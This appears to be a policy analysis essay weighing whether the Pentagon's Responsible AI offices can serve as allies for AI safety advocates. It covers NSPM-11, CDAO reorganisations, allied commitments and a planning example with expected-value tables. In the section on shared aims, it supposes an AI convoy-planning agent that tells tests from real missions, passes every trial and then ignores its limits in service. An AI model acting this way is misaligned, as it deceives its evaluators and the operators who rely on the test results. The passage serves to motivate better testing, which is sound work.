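Congress may pass stronger rules, but until it does, safety advocates (people and groups who try to prevent serious harm from advanced AI) have to work mostly with the people and documents the Pentagon already has. They therefore need to know whether the Responsible AI offices are allies inside the Pentagon.

An institutional ally is an organisation inside government that will do some of the advocates' work for its own reasons. It must share some of their aims, have the power to act on them, and last long enough to finish what it starts. An office that lacks one of these can still be useful, but advocates would be unwise to build a plan around it.

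### Where the aims meet

Responsible AI staff work mainly on reliability, traceability and operator trust. Many safety advocates worry more about loss of control, where people can no longer stop or correct an AI system, and about deceptive models, which behave well during tests and differently afterwards.

Ordinary testing is poor at catching deception. The target recogniser from the earlier example mislabels civilian trucks in snow whether or not it is being tested, so a test with enough trucks exposes the fault. Suppose DoD instead tests an AI agent that plans supply convoys and can tell a test from a real mission. The agent could pass every trial and then ignore its limits in service. The team would report that it passed, and operators would trust it more as a result. The toolkit's advice to monitor systems in use would help only if someone paid for the monitoring and knew what to look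 for.

The Pentagon's responsible AI principles still overlap with what safety advocates want. The "governable" principle covers noticing unintended behaviour and switching a system off, which people who fear loss of control also want. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, goes further by requiring "steerability", which is close to what alignment researchers study. In the text the White House published, Trump told agencies to prioritise research on steerability, controllability, robustness and reliability, and asked for plans for a national security AI test range, both subject to funding. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* treats the memorandum's demand for rigorous testing as a departure from the administration's earlier guidance.

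The Pentagon considers it dangerous for a supplier to be able to shut a system down, and NSPM-11 prohibits it. But many safety advocates see that ability as a safeguard, because a developer that discovers a serious fault in its model could withdraw it.

Safety advocates and these offices differ even more on whether to field a system at all. GAO notes that responsible AI is meant to speed up adoption, and the program's defenders agree. Plumb, who used to run the CDAO, and Horowitz call the choice between fast adoption and responsible use a "false dichotomy", and end by urging the Pentagon to "push the go button". Advocates will find people at the CDAO with a similar interest in better tests, but not in reducing the military's use of AI.

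### Power and staying power

The Responsible AI Division has little power of its own. It can't veto a program, and the components carry out most of the work. But its parent office, the CDAO, has primary policy oversight of AI under its charter. In his January memo, Hegseth directed the CDAO to bring existing AI guidance into line with the memo and, in the Department of War's text, to set criteria for "robust experimentation" with AI. Whoever drafts those documents can keep or drop a testing requirement, and an outside expert might influence that choice by suggesting well-written language. That influence is worth having, but it wouldn't let safety advocates stop an unsafe system.

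Staying power is the weakest of the three. Besides the moves of 2022 and 2025 and the new name in November 2026, decisions about autonomous systems are shifting to other organisations. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth ordered a new "direct reporting" manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. At the end of September he announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes guidance issued two months later to get it started. Even if the division survives these changes, the decisions advocates care about could be made elsewhere.

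### Arguments for relying on them

The best argument for relying on these offices is that the military needs AI that does what it is told. This need doesn't depend on the President's views about ethics, and NSPM-11 is good evidence that it survives a hostile administration. It gives the military much more reason to prevent failures that hurt the mission than failures that hurt other people. Loss of control, which safety advocates fear most, would hurt the mission badly, so the argument is stronger for that risk than for, say, bias.

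Career staff are another reason, because they serve under presidents of both parties and some clearly want this work to continue. Officials from four components told GAO that they had missed the Working Council's help. However, the cuts at the operational test office removed the kind of senior civilians who carried knowledge from one administration to the next. Advocates would do better to keep in touch with individual staff, even after they change jobs, than to rely on a particular office.

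The components also have their own oversight bodies, which could outlast the central division. According to EconoTimes, GAO found that every component it surveyed had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet to its chosen system. But a board's job can change, as happened at the Air Force. Before spending time on a board, an advocate should ask for its current mandate and an example of something it has stopped or changed.

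Finally, a later administration can revive old wording. Kathleen Hicks set a precedent in 2021 when she reaffirmed Mark Esper's principles after a change of party. A Secretary who liked the principles could do the same with one memo, but that wouldn't bring back the staff. The CDAO's charter alone took more than two years longer than planned, even under leaders who wanted it. Revived wording will be much more useful if people outside government have maintained the expertise in the meantime.

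### Arguments against

Almost all the Responsible AI documents are easy to cancel. Defenders can fairly reply that nobody is publicly known to have cancelled the main ones, and that documents that are easy to cancel are also easy to improve. Still, advocates shouldn't treat a gain in a DoD memo as permanent, and should try to get the same words into a contract or statute while the memo is in force.

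The program's link with speed is a harder problem. Plumb and Horowitz would answer that the link is an advantage, because it gives Responsible AI staff an argument that a Secretary in a hurry might accept. They also say DoD staff use the existing guardrails against catastrophic risks. But the argument from speed works only for safeguards that lead to wider use. If a test shows that a system shouldn't go into service at all, an office whose success depends on adoption has a reason to look for a compromise.

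The division is also very small, with only three people in post in February 2026. Outside help arguably counts for more as a result, since one good researcher would add a third to its capacity, but somebody has to read what outsiders send. GAO linked the Working Council's long gap partly to work on the GenAI Toolkit and partly to a government-wide effort on AI risk management, so useful extra work has crowded out basic coordination before. Advocates can help by offering the division a finished test, but requests that take up staff time, such as a monthly working group, may do harm.

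The most serious worry is that advocates will lend credibility to a program that doesn't constrain anyone. The CDAO's public claim that DoD deploys only AI aligned with the principles would sound more convincing with a well-known safety group listed as a partner. But if advocates refuse all contact, the people writing the tests will hear mainly from companies that sell AI. Technical help seems worth giving if advocates keep the right to publish their methods, record in writing any advice DoD rejects, and don't let DoD use their name to vouch for systems they haven't examined. If DoD won't accept these terms, cooperating would probably help its public relations more than it helps safety.

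### Whether the US still upholds its international commitments

The US has endorsed rules on military AI besides DoD's own. In October 2021 NATO's members, including the US, adopted six principles for using AI in defence, similar to DoD's five. In February 2023 the Biden administration launched its own norms, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. States that join it agree that military AI must comply with international law and that its use must be accountable, within "a responsible human chain of command and control". According to Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026), the US wanted to describe irresponsible behaviour in far more detail than the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) did, which ended the day the declaration was launched.

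Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, said that 51 countries had joined the declaration by early 2024 (Clark, *DOD Increases AI Capacity Through Strategy, Alignment*). He described its norms as the kind that DoD policy already set out in detail. But the declaration is "not a binding treaty" (CNAS, *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, 2024), so no court or treaty body can hold the US to it.

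The declaration's signatories had held a plenary meeting and set up working groups, but this work stopped in 2025 with the change of administration, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. In October 2025 the US also voted against a United Nations resolution on military AI that it had previously supported. The administration objected that the resolution risked leading to a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology and American troops. It also said settling the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation.

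Only 35 countries endorsed the final document of the third REAIM summit, held in Spain in February 2026, compared with about sixty for each of the earlier two, and neither the US nor China was among them (Horowitz and Kahn, *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*). Delegates quoted in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) said that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments reluctant to sign. China had also declined to support the 2024 document.

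The US is not publicly known to have withdrawn from the 2023 declaration, so it still formally stands, but nobody in Washington appears to be working on it. The declaration does poorly on the three tests that apply to DoD's domestic policies. Its text remains, but its working groups have stopped, and there is no sign that any American program acts on it.

The CDAO hosts the AI Partnership for Defense, a lower-level channel in which 16 defence institutions exchange advice on using data and AI. According to the CDAO, the Partnership met in June 2025, after DoD's own Working Council had stopped meeting. Its October 2024 meeting was about putting Responsible AI into practice, but the June 2025 meeting was about AI use cases "from identification to impact".

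### Six places to put the effort

An advocate with limited time has at least six options. The table lists early signs that someone could notice before the whole effort fails, though outsiders will need a contact in the program to see some of them.

| Option | Main cost | How it fails | Early sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Responsible AI office | A few days a month, and some public association with DoD | Posts stay empty, or leaders fold the division into another unit | The Working Council goes three months without meeting, or still has no charter in mid-2027 |
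| Component program teams | Months of expert time for each program, often with security clearances | A new manager drops the work, or the Barrier Removal Board waives the requirement | The safety limit disappears from the test plan or the contract |
| Test and evaluation staff | Original research, and often clearances | Leaders cut the testers or ignore their results | Systems enter service before the testers report |
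| Statute | Lobbying in both parties, often for more than one yearly bill | Congress passes weak wording, or DoD obeys the letter and cuts the staff | "Shall require" becomes "shall consider" in the final text |
| GAO and inspector general reviews | Little money, but a wait of about two years | DoD agrees to a recommendation and doesn't act | A year passes with no new information from DoD |
| Allied commitments | Work in several capitals | Washington stays away | The US sends no delegation, or its own forum doesn't meet for a year |

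Test and evaluation staff look like the best partners for technical work. Their job is to find faults, and a good test is useful to them whoever is President. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered the Pentagon (through the National Security Agency's director) and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard testing methods. He also told the government's personnel office to start building a reserve of outside AI experts who could help when needed. Safety researchers who join it may be able to get tests for deception into those methods. But Hegseth cut the operational test office by half even though it was established by statute and had a long history, so advocates can't count on the same staff being around in three years.

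Working with program teams has the most direct effect. Requiring that the target recogniser not be used in snow until it passes its test changes a real system, but someone has to repeat the work for the next program. The work is also more complicated now because Hegseth's memo requires every service chief and combatant commander to appoint an AI Integration Lead within 30 days. A component may now have one person promoting AI in its warfighting plans and another in charge of Responsible AI, and advocates need to find out which of them the program manager consults.

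Legislation is slower but lasts longer. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, both look to Congress. Nguyen wants it to write NSPM-11's assurance and accountability measures and the revised weapons rules into law, and to fund independent evaluation. Horowitz is warier, mentioning concerns that parts of the administration might not feel bound by Congress's rules. The treatment of the test office and the civilian protection center gives those concerns some support, though both would probably have fared worse without a statute.

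Advocates have had some success in Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, lists section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defence act among its policy wins in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* and says the section puts oversight on a "durable institutional footing". That slightly overstates the permanence of a team that ends by 2030. The next chance is the fiscal 2027 act. By mid-October 2026 the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The Senate draft has the stronger rules on autonomous weapons, so contacting the staff who are reconciling the two texts may be more useful at this stage than meetings at the CDAO.

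Supporting audits takes few resources and is underrated. GAO usually reviews what Congress asks it to, so advocates can suggest questions to committee staff and then point auditors to evidence. The results can be influential. For example, DoD put the principles of GAO's AI accountability framework into its 2023 AI strategy, which satisfied one of GAO's recommendations. The main drawback is that audits are slow. The audit of Responsible AI ran from September 2024 to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny, and the survey answers were 14 months old when GAO published them.

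The DoD Inspector General marks a recommendation "resolved" once managers agree to act on it or propose a fix, and "closed" only after checking the work. An advocate who reads "resolved" as "done" will stop pushing too early. GAO still lists both of its October 2026 recommendations as open and has set no date for completing them.

Audits can also reach beyond the Responsible AI offices. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that federal agencies' reported use of AI more than doubled from 2023 to 2024, and recommended that agencies collect lessons from their purchases. A follow-up on whether DoD's contracts let it test models for deception or withdraw a faulty one could be very useful, because the CDAO's small division cannot review every contract.

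Allied commitments are currently the weakest option for changing American policy, but they may still be worth some effort from groups already based in allied countries. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that middle powers could use the REAIM summits to take over the declaration's work on helping militaries build expertise. Allies could also ask for test records before they connect American AI to their networks, and a commander who needs those networks would have a practical reason to provide the records. This would work best in NATO, where forces have to operate together, though strained relations make it harder to ask.

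### A four-year project and the next reorganisation

Suppose a nonprofit wants to develop a test of whether AI agents behave differently when they know people are watching. It expects the work to take four years, and the CDAO offers to sponsor it with data and access to systems. Is the office likely to last that long?

A four-year project that relies on the Pentagon's AI office has roughly a two in three chance of going through a reorganisation, if reorganisations come at random at their past average rate. Shanahan's memo created the JAIC on 27 June 2018, the CDAO replaced it in 2022 and was due to reach full operation on 1 June that year, and Feinberg moved the CDAO on 14 August 2025. The gaps are 3.9 and 3.2 years, or 3.6 on average. At that rate, the chance of avoiding a reorganisation is about 76% in any one year and about 33% over four years. Two gaps are very little evidence, and the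 95% confidence interval for the chance of a reorganisation during the project runs from about 13% to 96%.

A reorganisation needn't end the project. After the 2022 reorganisation, DoD published the Pathway and the toolkit, and Responsible AI benefited from the new office. After the 2025 move, the CDAO left most of its Responsible AI posts empty. With one good outcome and one bad one, a reasonable guess is that a reorganisation ends a sponsor's support half the time.

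The nonprofit can plan in two ways. It can do the whole project in one piece, worth 100 points if it finishes and nothing if the support ends early. Or it can divide the work into four one-year pieces that testers can use separately. Suppose each piece is worth 20 points, for a total of 80, because dividing the work wastes some effort. The expected values are:

| Share of reorganisations that end the support | One four-year project | Four one-year pieces |
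|---|---|---|
| All | 33 | 42 |
| Half | 57 | 57 |
| A quarter | 76 | 67 |

At the best guess of one half, the two plans do equally well. The table leaves out other things that can end the support, such as a budget cut or the departure of the one official who cared about it. These all favour the shorter pieces, as would any value the nonprofit places on having something to show before the end.

A second sponsor, such as a service's test organisation, would also help. If each sponsor independently had a 57% chance of lasting four years, there would be an 82% chance that at least one lasted. But the same Secretary can cut both, so the gain would be smaller. It would be larger if the second sponsor were outside DoD, at a university or an allied defence ministry, though it could offer less access to American systems.

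Reorganisations probably don't come at random, since all three events came within the first 18 months of a new President's term. If that pattern holds, the most dangerous period for a project starting in January 2027 begins in January 2029, when the next President takes office, and the two years before it should be somewhat safer. Hegseth reorganises the department often, so disruption is still likely in those two years, but the nonprofit has a good reason to do the most important work first. It could use the CDAO for access in 2027, give service testers a basic version of the test by the end of 2028, and publish as much of the method as security allows, so that a later office can pick it up even if the original sponsor is gone.
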